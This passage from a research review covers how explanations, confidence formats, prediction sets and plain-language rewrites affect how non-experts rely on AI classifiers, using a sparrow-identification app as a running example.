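Editing also had a small effect on trust. People who edited the sparrow concepts agreed less than the label-only group that the system could outperform a novice (median 4 versus 5 on a seven-point scale). That may be a sensible reaction to seeing the system's mistakes. In an exploratory analysis, wrongly detected concepts tended to make people reject correct answers when the list was fixed, but not when they could edit it.

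### Experts and lay people making corrections

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested concept bottleneck models with experts and lay people. The experts were 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each classified ten skin photos as melanoma or a harmless growth, with help from a model that was right on seven. They could change the model's concept scores with sliders, and some also saw heat maps.

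When the experts left the concepts alone, they agreed with the model in 82% of cases, which suggests they relied too much on a model with 70% accuracy. When they changed a concept, they agreed with the model's original answer only 66% of the time. Furby and colleagues think editing brought the experts' trust closer to the model's true accuracy. But a 66% agreement rate doesn't show that the experts agreed with the right answers, and they may have used the sliders mainly when they already had doubts. Experts who edited concepts got 78.6% of diagnoses right, compared with 78.0% for those who didn't.

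The lay study had 104 participants, mostly university staff and students, who played blackjack. A model suggested the next move from images of the cards. Half the participants had a model with about 99% accuracy, and half had one whose accuracy the researchers had deliberately reduced to 81%. The table shows how often participants chose the best move.

| Model | No explanation | Fixed concepts |
|---|---|---|
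| Accurate | 84.6% | 91.0% |
| Less accurate | 78.1% | 81.4% |

Concepts such as the total value of the player's cards led to a significant improvement overall, but editing them did not. Lay people agreed with the model more often when they edited the concepts (87% against 77%), but they were not significantly more accurate. Furby and colleagues describe this as possible over-trust, and suggest that lay people may follow a model when unsure, whereas the dermatologists could treat it as a second opinion.

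Human corrections also worked less well than the simulated ones that Koh and colleagues had tested. The human corrections often made the concept scores more accurate without improving the model's answer. Furby and colleagues suspect that people and models weigh concepts differently. Another likely reason is that many changes weren't corrections. The researchers classed 45 of the experts' 93 changes as exploring the model or expressing uncertainty.

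The questionnaire showed how little ratings can reveal. Lay people who used the accurate model without any explanation rated the quality of its explanations at 0.74 out of 1. Several groups that did have concepts gave the same score, and the highest was only 0.78. Each person saw only one version, so they had nothing to compare it with.

Both studies had only 13 people in each lay group, so they could easily have missed a real benefit from editing. Bogani and colleagues also criticise the sliders, because a value halfway between present and absent is hard to interpret for a concept such as "the dealer's card is a ten". Their own participants could only switch concepts on or off.

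Explanations don't always help experts. In *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*, Nicolson (2024) tested a prototype model with sonographers who estimated the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images. Explanations could lower the sonographers' trust and performance when the model's reasons didn't match how they made their own estimates.

### Showing similar training images

Example-based explanations may suit people who don't know which features to look for. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) recruited 98 native English speakers to judge a model that reads handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script. Participants saw a digit, the model's answer and three training images of the predicted digit.

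The usual method shows the training images that are closest to the new one in the network's internal representation. This can make a mistake look reasonable. If the model misreads an untidy 4 as a 5, the method may find untidy 5s that happen to resemble it. Ford and Keane's method shows typical examples instead:

1. It finds the regions that matter most for recognising each digit and makes a mask for each region.
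2. It builds a typical image of the digit from the median value of each pixel across the training images.
3. It measures how far each training image of the predicted digit differs from the typical one within those regions.
4. It shows the three images with the smallest difference.

If $N$ is a training image, $P$ is the typical image and $M_i$ is a mask that keeps only region $i$, the difference is

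$$L = \rho \sum_i \lVert M_i \odot (N - P) \rVert^2$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel and $\rho$ is a constant, which Ford and Keane set to 1. For a single region of two pixels, with values 0.9 and 0.2 in the training image and 0.8 and 0.6 in the typical one, the difference is 0.1² + 0.4² = 0.17.

The new image doesn't appear in this formula, so it affects the ranking only through the digit the model predicts. The examples therefore show what that digit normally looks like, which can help people check the answer but explains little about why the model chose it.

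Typical examples helped participants check the model's answers better than the usual examples did. Participants rated how correct each answer was from 1 to 5, and the model was wrong on half of the 36 test images. Wrong answers received an average rating of 2.49 with typical examples and 2.83 with the usual ones, while right answers received almost the same rating in both groups (4.33 and 4.35). Participants shown typical examples also judged more answers correctly (70% against 65%) and took less time per image (12.9 seconds against 15.7). Yet they rated the examples no more helpful and the system no more trustworthy, so a developer who relied on those ratings would have missed the improvement.

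Ford and Keane had no group without examples, so their study can't show how much examples help compared with the answer alone. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a study by Chen and colleagues that gives some indirect support for using examples. The study used tables of data and short texts, and only example-based explanations improved people's overall performance. It is unclear whether this holds for photos of natural scenes, since a neat digit is much easier to compare by eye than a sparrow that is partly turned away.

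### Why explanations persuade people of wrong answers

An explanation can be true and still mislead. If an app misidentifies a Lincoln's sparrow as a song sparrow and points to the streaked chest, which both species have, a user can confirm the streaks in the photo and accept the answer. Only someone who already knows the birds would notice that the streaks don't rule out a Lincoln's sparrow.

People may also respond more to the presence of an explanation than to its content. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which participants took explanations as a general sign that the system was competent. When the model was wrong, participants performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

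Experiments with text show the same problem. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found with 308 people that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 49.8% of the time after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8% after also reading an explanation, but the explanation made them more confident.

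Wrong explanations do further harm. Baer and colleagues summarise a study by Morrison and colleagues in which people classified birds with AI help, and some got deliberately misleading explanations. These explanations lowered accuracy, especially among non-experts. In a similar study by Spitzer and colleagues on architectural styles, people who had worked with wrong explanations also did worse afterwards on their own.

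Changing the type of explanation may not reduce over-reliance on AI. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that it made no difference when people judged factual claims with AI support. Some participants caught errors by comparing the explanation with the evidence, which suggests that designs should make this comparison easier.

Several designs do that. Editable concepts let a user test a reason against the photo, and typical examples show what the named class should look like. In Kim and Vaughan's experiment, people relied less on wrong answers when the system gave sources or when its explanation visibly contradicted itself. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* recommends making users check an answer before they can accept it, for instance by asking them why it might be wrong. An app could ask whether the streaks in the sparrow photo are broad or fine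 before it names a species.

Certainty or quality scores are another option. Quality scores for explanations reduced over-reliance in *Believing without Seeing* (2025), but five medical experts in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) agreed with 40% of wrong predictions despite seeing uncertainty scores.

Letting people interact with a model doesn't necessarily make their decisions more accurate. Furby and colleagues cite a study in which people labelled images with a model's help. Those who could choose which part of the image the model focused on were right 72.7% of the time, compared with 73.6% for those who only saw fixed predictions. To help, an interactive feature probably has to direct users' attention to something they can judge.

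### Who took part

Most of these participants were paid online volunteers, and "non-expert" covers people with quite different backgrounds.

| Study | Participants | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 950 online workers | On average, between having heard of machine learning and knowing the basics |
| Bogani and colleagues | 705 native English speakers in the UK | More than a third had studied or built AI systems |
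| Furby and colleagues, lay study | 104 people, mostly university staff and students | From Blackjack novices to skilled players |
| Furby and colleagues, expert study | 12 medical staff | Expertise in dermatology |
| Ford and Keane | 98 native English speakers | Chosen as people unlikely to know Kannada script |
| Baer and colleagues | 200 people in the UK and US | All had a degree, and a third had a technical background |

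We can learn little from these groups about children, people with little formal education or people who rarely use computers. Some participants in Bogani's experiments also knew more about AI than a typical member of the public.

Bogani and colleagues excluded 38% of the people they recruited for the sparrow experiment, mostly for failing attention checks. Most of those failures were in the group without AI support, so the people left in that group may have been unusually attentive. This could make the support look less useful than it is. Partway through, the researchers stopped assigning people at random in order to fill the smaller groups, although the results were the same for the first 400 recruits alone.

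The tasks were simpler than most real uses. Bogani's participants chose between two species, while a bird app may choose among thousands and need far more than six concepts. Furby and colleagues cite evidence that people prefer to see 32 concepts or fewer, but the standard concept model for CUB has 112. Nothing serious depended on the answers, and a patient worried about a scan may read an explanation very differently from someone paid to classify birds. The sessions, about 7 to 14 minutes in HIVE and 12 in Baer's study, were too short to show whether someone who uses an app for months learns where it tends to go wrong.

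## Telling non-experts how certain a model is

An app can have a well-tested confidence score and still mislead people who misread the way it presents that score. For the sparrow on the fence post, it could choose among several formats:

| Format | What the app might show |
|---|---|
| Percentage | "Song sparrow: 70%" |
| Frequency | "Song sparrow. Wrong in about 3 of 10 such photographs" |
| Verbal phrase | "Probably a song sparrow" |
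| Colour | "Song sparrow" on an amber background |
| List of possible answers | "Song sparrow or Lincoln's sparrow" |
| Abstention with a reason | "Can't tell. The chest is too blurred to show how wide the streaks are" |

The 70% is a made-up example. Suppose the model gave song sparrow a probability of 58%, and its developer had tested it on phone photos with known labels. For 200 of those photos, the model's top probability was between 50% and 65%, and its answer was right for 140 of them. The app should then report 70%, because that is how often the model was right when its top probability was in that range.

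### What a percentage refers to

"Song sparrow: 70%" sounds exact, but it is unclear what the percentage refers to. A user might think that 70% of the bird's features match, or that seven in ten experts would agree.

Non-experts also misread the probabilities in weather forecasts. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked 750 people in five cities what that phrase means. To a meteorologist, it means that three out of ten days like today are followed by a day with some rain. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose this meaning. In Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens, the most common choice was that it would rain for 30% of the time, and people most often picked the meteorologists' meaning as the least appropriate. A few people thought that three in ten forecasters expected rain.

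People who had lived with such forecasts for more of their lives chose the right meaning more often, but the correlation was weak (0.2). An app's developer therefore can't count on users working out what its percentages mean.

Gigerenzer and colleagues also describe a psychiatrist who told patients that Prozac carried a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. Many patients thought this meant something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters. The psychiatrist meant that three to five of every ten patients had such problems, and patients seemed less anxious when the risk was explained that way.

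Both examples leave out the reference class, the group of cases that the number describes. A complete statement about the sparrow would be "In tests on phone photos, the app was right about 7 times in 10 when it gave a score like this." Mentioning phone photos also helps readers see when the figure may not apply, for example to a picture taken through a telescope.

The accuracy figure can change depending on which group of photos is used to calculate it. If the model was right on 70% of all phone photos with this score but only 50% of the blurred ones, the 50% figure is more useful for the fence-post bird. But the group has to be large enough, because with only ten blurred photos with this score in the test, one more mistake would lower the figure by ten percentage points.

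### Frequencies

Saying which group a probability applies to probably matters more than choosing between a percentage and a frequency. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write medical decision aids, accepts both "10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes" and "10% of those with pre-diabetes". It advises against "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%", which names no group.

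A frequency such as "3 of 10" makes it harder to leave out the group, because a noun has to follow it. According to *Beyond Fracture Probability*, a review on explaining the risk of broken bones, people consistently find frequencies easier than percentages. The review also recommends icon arrays, pictures of, say, 100 small figures with some highlighted. These help even people who are very uncomfortable with numbers.

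Seven of the 14 people interviewed for *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* said that frequencies were hard to understand, and one gave "190 out of 1000" as an example. Three said that frequencies made the risk seem higher. Smaller, rounder numbers may avoid some of these problems. *Strategies for communicating scientific evidence on healthcare to managers and the population* summarises earlier advice to round figures, use 10, 100 or 1,000 as the total, and keep the same total throughout.

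Keeping the same total matters because the same ratio can seem more or less likely depending on the numbers used to express it. The same summary reports that an event seems less likely as "1 in 10" than as the same ratio in larger numbers. Ancker, Benda and colleagues found in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* that both "1 in X" wording and describing an event as a gain or a loss change how likely it seems. An app that reported "right in 7 of 10" for one bird and "wrong in 3 of 10" for another could make the same certainty look different. Stating both counts each time, as in "right in about 7 of 10 such photos and wrong in 3", avoids this.

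### Words and colours

Words like "probably" are easy to read, but people disagree widely about what they mean. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* reviewed 33 studies of how lay people understand such terms. The average estimate for "rare" ranged from 7% to 21% across studies, and for "common" from 34% to 71%. Individual readers must have differed even more, since these are averages.

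Professionals disagree about what "likely" means too. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* found that ten of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took it to mean 50% or less. Some members of the public put it below 10% and others at 100%. Official definitions also vary. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* shows that "likely" means 66–90% to the European Food Safety Authority, 66–100% to the UN's climate panel and 60–90% to NATO.

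Putting a number next to a probability word helps readers more than publishing a table of definitions. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* cites research in which giving readers the climate panel's table only slightly improved their interpretations. In *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects*, people judged risks more accurately when they got both words and numbers than when they got words alone.

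People tend to overestimate the risk of side effects from words alone. *Words or numbers?*, which combined results from ten studies, found that readers' estimates were higher with words than with numbers, by about 35 percentage points for "common" side effects and about 10 points for "rare" ones. Even among people who received numbers, only 9–50% gave the right figure. Still, in the review of 33 studies, most participants preferred to have numbers, alone or with words, in 10 of the 12 samples with data on preferences.

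This evidence comes mostly from medicine and natural hazards, and people may not worry about a bird's name as they do about a side effect. Some newer experiments use AI output directly. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people rated how likely an AI's messages were to be correct. Hedged messages averaged 56 out of 100, compared with 67 and 78 for two versions without hedging. So people do notice hedges, but a hedge is a useful warning only if the model hedges more often when it is wrong. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites a study in which people's reactions to a language model's expressions of doubt depended heavily on how the model phrased them.

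More detail about uncertainty can backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports an experiment that compared uncertainty marks at several levels of detail in a language model's answers. Marking individual tokens made people agree with the AI more, apparently without helping them find its errors. Marking the relationships stated in an answer made people follow fewer links and search the web less, as if the answer had already been checked. An uncertainty score for the whole answer made people less confident in their own final decisions.

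There is less evidence on colour. *Effective communication and public engagement strategies to counter misinformation about infectious diseases* notes that green for better and red for worse is quick to read, but that it can bias people's interpretation and some readers can't tell the colours apart. Colours, like words, can also be vague, so amber could mean 50% to one user and 80% to another. In apps with heat maps, red often marks the most important part of the photo, so a red label for a doubtful answer would give the colour two meanings. Colour seems best used alongside a number or a phrase.

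### Lists of possible answers

A list such as "song sparrow or Lincoln's sparrow" shows the user the alternatives. A developer can use conformal prediction to make the lists longer when the model is less certain, so that a chosen share of the lists, such as 90%, contains the right answer.

Two experiments from 2024 tested whether such lists help people label images. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) showed participants photos of household objects from awkward angles for 0.22 seconds each. Participants chose from 20 labels. One group of 50 had no help, another saw the model's top three answers, and a third saw a conformal set. The model, CLIP, labelled 83.3% of the photos correctly by itself.

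The top three answers and the conformal sets contained the right label about equally often (95.0% and 94.1%), but the sets averaged 1.68 labels instead of three. People with sets were more accurate than people without help (by 0.8 standard deviations, p = 0.00005) and people with the top three answers (by 0.5 standard deviations, p = 0.01). People with the top three answers weren't significantly more accurate than people without help. Most of the benefit of sets came from photos where the set had a single label.

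The researchers ran the same comparison on two text tasks, with similar results. In one, people chose the emotion expressed in an online comment and were right 59.1% of the time with sets averaging 2.49 labels. They were right 56.9% of the time with sets from a less careful procedure, which averaged 2.77 labels, and 55.4% of the time with the model's top three answers. The model alone was right 67.2% of the time, so people with help did worse than they would have by always accepting its first answer. In the photo task, people beat the model even without help.

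The sets also passed on some of the model's weaknesses. CLIP was poor at recognising bandages, batteries and buckets, and people with sets tended to do worse on such objects than people without help.

Many apps show a single answer and its probability. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) compared this format with conformal sets, a comparison Cresswell and colleagues didn't make. In the study, 600 people each labeled 16 photos, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. They saw either no predictions, the model's top answer with its probability, its top ten answers with their probabilities, or a conformal set without probabilities. Three-quarters of the photos had heavy blur, snow or frost added, unlike the photos used to calibrate the sets.

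Overall, people labelled 41% of photos correctly without predictions, 63% with the model's top answer, 64% with its top ten and 66% with prediction sets. The last three results differ little overall, but they differ more for particular kinds of photo. "Hard" here means hard for the model.

| Photos | Average labels in the set | Top answer | Top ten | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, hard, smaller sets | 8 | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
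| Altered, easy | 5 or 28 | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Altered, hard, smaller sets | 30 | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Altered, hard, larger sets | 91 | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

On the easy altered photos, all three displays always included the right label, yet people did worst with sets, even though the smaller sets averaged only five labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the probabilities shown with the top ten may have made the right label easier to find. On the hard altered photos, the sets helped because they contained the right label 90% of the time, while the top answer was almost never right, but they had to be very long to do so. For other selections of altered photos, the sets contained the right label about 80% of the time, short of the intended 95%.

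Long lists are hard to use even when they include the right label. When people using the sets chose a wrong label for an unaltered photo, the set contained the right one 60% of the time. People didn't seem to recognise how much the sets had helped. They were willing to pay about $1.78 on average to use them again, compared with $1.84 for the top ten, though they had earned slightly more with the sets.

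### When lists mislead

In the emotion task, participants read "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of:" followed by the labels. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that such a statement is wrong because the guarantee holds on average, not for one particular list. Better wording for the bird app would be "In our tests, lists like this included the right species about 9 times in 10."

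Hullman and colleagues also point out that a set doesn't show how likely each item is, so it's unclear how people should choose among them. Suppose a doctor sees a list with eczema and melanoma for a photo of a patient's skin. The right next step may depend on whether the chance of melanoma is 2% or 40%, which the list doesn't show. The fence-post list would be more useful if it put song sparrow first and gave tested probabilities for both species.

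Lists of possible answers may also help some groups more than others. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) asked people to name the occupation of a person in a photo. Compared with no help, ordinary conformal sets raised the odds of a right answer by 34% for photos of younger people but by only 8% for photos of older people, on which the model was less accurate. The researchers then made the sets equally likely to contain the right answer for every age group, which many in the field regard as the fair approach. With these sets, the odds rose by 37% for photos of younger people and fell by 9% for photos of older people, again compared with no help.

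This happened because the only way to include the right answer more often for a difficult group is to add labels. The difference in average set size between age groups grew from 0.75 labels to 3.16, and larger sets help people less. The figures for older people aren't statistically significant, but the gap between groups also widened in two other tasks, which used text and sound.

Cresswell and colleagues recommend making set sizes equal instead. That makes sense when people can often recognise the answer without the list, as with occupations. It is riskier when they depend on the list, because sets of equal size will omit the right answer more often for the difficult group. In a bird app, a beginner who has never heard of a Lincoln's sparrow won't think of it unless the list includes it.

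Users should also be free to choose an answer outside the prediction set. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies systems that require people to choose from the set, and finds a trade-off between accuracy and harm. These systems can raise average accuracy, but they harm people who would have been right on their own when the correct answer isn't in the set.

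### Declining to answer, with a reason

The experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives some indirect support for withholding doubtful answers. On the hard altered photos with the largest sets, people who saw no predictions were right 52.2% of the time, about the same as people who saw sets and well above those who saw the top answer or the top ten. But on hard altered photos with smaller sets, people without predictions were right only 23.6% of the time, so withholding the sets there would have made people much less accurate. An app should decline to answer when its suggestions don't improve on what people can do alone. Developers can find out when that is only by testing people as well as the model.

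The people without predictions never saw a refusal, so the experiment doesn't show how users react to "Can't tell". Some might think nobody could identify the bird. Explaining the refusal can prevent that and help users decide whether to take another photo or, if the model has never been trained on the species, ask a person.

The reason the app gives has to be true, though. An answering model may write that a photo is too dark just because people often give that reason. A separate check of brightness or sharpness, like the one Ferdous recommended, gives the app better evidence for its message.

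### Scoring the explanation

Sometimes users can't check an answer because they can't see the image, as when a blind person asks an app about a photo. A fluent explanation can then be very persuasive. *Believing without Seeing* introduces two scores from 0 to 1 for warning people about bad explanations.

Visual Fidelity measures how much of the explanation is true of the image. A language model, GPT-4o, turns the explanation's claims about the image into questions to which "yes" would confirm the claim. A vision-language model, by default also GPT-4o, then answers them by looking at the image. If there are $K$ questions and $a_i$ is the answer to question $i$, the score is the share of "yes" answers:

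$$S_{\text{VF}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}[a_i = \text{yes}]$$

Contrastiveness measures whether the explanation rules out other answers. The method first hides any mention of the possible answers in the explanation, so that the word "noon" can't give the answer away. It then turns each possible answer into a statement, such as "The photo was taken at noon". Another model estimates the probability that the explanation supports each statement. If $P$ is the explanation with the answers hidden, $h_0$ is the statement for the model's answer and $h_j$ is the statement for answer $j$, the score is

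$$S_{\text{Contr}} = \frac{\Pr(P \text{ supports } h_0)}{\sum_j \Pr(P \text{ supports } h_j)}$$

In the paper's example, someone asks the model whether a photo shows morning, noon, afternoon or dawn. It answers "noon", but the right answer is afternoon. Its explanation mentions a clock on a building and shadows that suggest the sun is at its highest point. The claim about the sun is false, and Visual Fidelity is 0.50. The explanation never gives the time on the clock, so it fits other answers too. Its support is 0.98 for noon, 0.72 for afternoon, 0.01 for morning and almost nothing for dawn, so Contrastiveness is 0.98/(0.98 + 0.72 + 0.01) = 0.57. Multiplying the two scores gives 0.29, which is low enough to be a clear warning.

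The two scores detect different faults. Suppose an app says the fence-post bird is a song sparrow because it is small and brown and has a streaked chest. The bird does have all these features, so Visual Fidelity is 1. But the description fits a Lincoln's sparrow just as well, so Contrastiveness would be about 0.5 if those were the only two choices. Neither score measures whether the explanation reflects how the model reached its answer, so an explanation could score 1 on both even if the model had relied on the reeds.

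The researchers tested the scores with people who saw a question, the model's answer and its explanation, but not the image. Participants said whether the answer was correct, incorrect or impossible to judge. The questions came from A-OKVQA and from VizWiz, which contains photos and questions from blind people. For each dataset, 30 people took part in each condition and gave 300 judgements on 100 questions.

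On A-OKVQA, showing the product of the two scores raised accuracy by 11.1 percentage points compared with showing only the explanation. Over-reliance fell by 15.4 points, and the rate at which people rejected right answers fell by 5.3 points. Showing either score alone reduced over-reliance by only about 2 to 4 points. The trends on VizWiz were similar. These figures leave out every "unsure" response, so part of the gain could come from people declining to judge the hardest cases. The comparison also doesn't show whether a score without an explanation would have worked as well.

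People seemed to respond to the number and pay little attention to its name. Accuracy and over-reliance hardly changed when the researchers labeled the same numbers "Visual Fidelity", "Contrastiveness" or "AI confidence". A developer therefore can't expect users to understand a score from its label.

Replacing the numbers with descriptions had mixed results. The Visual Fidelity description, which listed the details the checking model had and hadn't confirmed, improved accuracy and reduced over-reliance, both alone and combined with a Contrastiveness description. The Contrastiveness description, which named other answers the explanation might support, lowered accuracy when shown alone. Listing unconfirmed details gives people something specific to doubt, but naming other answers may just confuse people who can't see the image to choose between them.

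In a further test, the researchers gave several kinds of score the same label and compared their calibration. Calibration error explained about 60% of the variance in people's accuracy, and about the same share for over-reliance. Better-calibrated scores led to better decisions. The 60% figure is rough because the test covered only a few kinds of score. Calibration may not be the only property that matters. Across three models on A-OKVQA, the product of the two scores was less well calibrated than their average (an error of 0.18 against 0.08), but it separated right answers from wrong ones more widely.

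The scores themselves worked poorly for some models on VizWiz. For LLaVA, the product was 0.17 higher on average when the answer was right than when it was wrong. For Qwen2.5-VL the difference was 0.08, which was not statistically significant, and for GPT-4o the product was slightly higher for wrong answers. The researchers attribute this mainly to the dataset, which marks some valid answers as wrong. VizWiz also has no fixed answer choices, so a language model generated the rival answers, and Contrastiveness depends on how plausible those are.

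These scores are meant to help blind users, among others, but the researchers didn't select participants for blindness. The participants were native English speakers in the US with higher education, and they judged photos that strangers had taken. A blind person who asks an app about a tin in their own kitchen knows what they bought and can feel or shake the tin, so they may catch some mistakes that the participants could not. They are also at greater risk if the app reports high confidence in a wrong answer about something like a medicine bottle.

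## Turning a technical explanation into plain language

A tested certainty score helps people decide how far to rely on an answer, but it gives them no reason for the answer. The reasons that researchers can extract from a model, such as heat maps and concept contributions, are hard for most people to use as they stand. Turning them into plain language takes six steps:

1. Find out what the reader has to decide.
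2. Choose the contrast that matters for that decision, such as why song sparrow and not Lincoln's sparrow.
3. Select the few causes that account for the difference.
4. Replace technical terms without changing what they claim.
5. State the limits, including how often such answers are wrong.
6. Test whether readers understood.

The first step is to identify what the reader has to decide, because that affects the rest of the explanation. Someone keeping a private list of birds needs less detail than someone reporting a rare species to a scientific survey.

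### Why this and not that

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. According to this research, people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of some alternative, which philosophers call the foil. For example, "because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door instead of leaving it closed, but not why she opened it instead of turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason to do either.

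The explanation "because it has a streaked chest" rules out a house sparrow but not a Lincoln's sparrow. *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025) gives the example of a spout, which may be enough to explain why an image shows a teapot and not a vase, but doesn't fully explain what makes something a teapot.

Explaining why a model gave one answer rather than another is shorter than explaining the answer in full, because the explanation can leave out any cause that supports both answers equally. Miller criticised AI researchers for answering such questions with two complete explanations, which leaves the reader to find the difference. *From Feature Importance to Natural Language Explanations Using LLMs with RAG* (2024) makes the same criticism seven years later.

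*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben, who doubts that all causal explanations are contrastive and thinks traditional theories could handle the contrast anyway. His objection matters little for an app, where a contrast is useful because it is easier to produce than a full account of the model.

Readers seldom state their foil, the alternative they have in mind, so Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tried predicting it in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. In their experiment, 628 people chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. For one group, a model trained on other people's choices predicted the most likely wrong answer, and the explanation compared the AI's suggestion with that answer. Everyone then did similar tasks without help. The table gives their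 scores, adjusted for how well they did beforehand.

| Help during the task | Right answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Reasons for the AI's suggestion only | 39% |
| Contrast with a random alternative | 41% |
| Contrast with the person's own first answer | 43% |
| Contrast with a predicted wrong answer | 47% |

People who saw the predicted contrast learned significantly more than those who saw only reasons for the AI's suggestion, and their decisions during the task were no less accurate. There is weaker evidence that the foil has to be the right one. The predicted foil was only marginally better than a random one, and comparing the suggestion with the person's actual first answer was not significantly better than giving only reasons for the suggestion.

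In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026), 104 people read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. They preferred contrastive explanations in two of six scenarios and full explanations in two others. Contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones, but not significantly more than no explanation. In two scenarios, people who read full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read none.

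One unpopular contrastive explanation covered only why the robot used a spatula instead of tossing the pancake, so it omitted that the pancake was ready to turn. Winikoff suspects readers never expected the robot to toss it. A bird app can avoid this problem by letting users name the alternative, as in "Why not a house sparrow?"

### Selecting the causes

An event can have endless causes, and people usually pick one or two to explain it. Miller warns that cognitive biases influence this choice, so a short explanation isn't necessarily fair.

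Studies of people using models, such as the house-price experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, give some support for keeping explanations short. In another study, summarised in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), primary care physicians who got a fuller explanation from a diagnostic system relied on it too much. But *Selective Explanations* (2023), which used people's input to choose which reasons to show, found that selection reduced over-reliance when cases were drawn at random and not when the set of cases was fixed. In both tests, people felt they understood the AI better with selected explanations.

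A writer should rank causes by how much they separate the two answers, and not by how much they support the winner. Buçinca and colleagues did this by calculating, for each property $j$ of an exercise,

$$\Delta_j = w_j\, g_j(\text{AI's choice}) - w_j\, g_j(\text{foil})$$

where $g_j$ measures how well the exercise suits the character on that property and $w_j$ is the property's weight. A property with a difference of zero stays out of the explanation.

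Miller also found that people find statistical explanations unsatisfying unless they include a cause. A user who reads "Most birds like this are song sparrows" doesn't learn which features of this bird led the app to its answer. The user still needs to know how often the app is wrong, but that belongs with the explanation of the answer's limits.

### The sparrow rewritten twice

Suppose someone photographs the fence-post bird again at dusk, and a model that divides its scores exactly among concepts produces this record. The numbers are invented.

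| Concept | Song sparrow | Lincoln's sparrow | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad streaks | 1.50 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Reeds | 1.10 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Brown plumage | 1.30 | 1.30 | 0 |
| Head shape | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Total | 4.40 | 3.45 | 0.95 |

With only these two species on the list, a gap of 0.95 gives song sparrow a probability of 0.72. The developer has tested the app on 200 photos for which its top probability was between 0.65 and 0.80. It was right on 120 of the 150 photos taken in good light, but on only 30 of the 50 taken in poor light.

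The reader wants to know whether to add a song sparrow to a list of sightings. A two-sentence notice could be:

> This looks more like a song sparrow than a Lincoln's sparrow, mainly because the streaks on its chest seem broad. The photo is dark, and on dark photos with a score like this, the app is right about 6 times in 10 and wrong about 4.

A reader who taps for more could get a paragraph:

> The app found two likely species, song sparrow and Lincoln's sparrow. Song sparrow scored higher mainly because the chest streaks seem broad, and a Lincoln's sparrow has finer ones. The reeds behind the bird also counted towards song sparrow, but they are weak evidence because either species may perch near reeds. Colour and head shape made no difference. The photo is dark, and in our tests the app was right on about 6 in 10 dark photos with a score like this, compared with 8 in 10 in good light.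 The best check is a sharp photo of the chest in daylight.

Each version leaves something out:

| Item in the record | Notice | Paragraph | If a writer leaves it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second species | Kept | Kept | Misleading, because the choice seems settled |
| Results in poor light | Kept | Kept | Misleading, because the answer seems safer than it is |
| Reeds | Left out | Kept | Misleading for anyone checking the reason |
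| Colour and head shape | Left out | Kept | Harmless |
| Scores and the 0.72 | Left out | Left out | Harmless |

The reeds supplied more than a third of the gap, but the notice alludes to them only with the word "mainly". That is just about acceptable because the streaks alone would still favour song sparrow, with a gap of 0.60 and a probability of 0.65. If the reeds had contributed 0.60 and the streaks 0.35, a notice that mentioned only the streaks would be false.

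Leaving out the 0.72 score is better than printing it, because the app was right on only 60% of dark photos with similar scores.

Replacing technical terms can also change what a sentence claims. A high score for "broad streaks" describes the model's output, so rewording it as "the streaks are broad" turns it into a claim about the bird. "The streaks seem broad" allows for the detector being wrong. The writer also needs evidence that the concept responds to streak width, since its name may not match what it measures.

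The test results show that the app is less accurate at dusk, but not why. The paragraph therefore doesn't say that the streaks blur together, although that is a plausible cause. It does include two facts that aren't in the record, the width of a Lincoln's sparrow's streaks and where the birds perch, so someone who knows birds has to check them.

### One decision or the whole system

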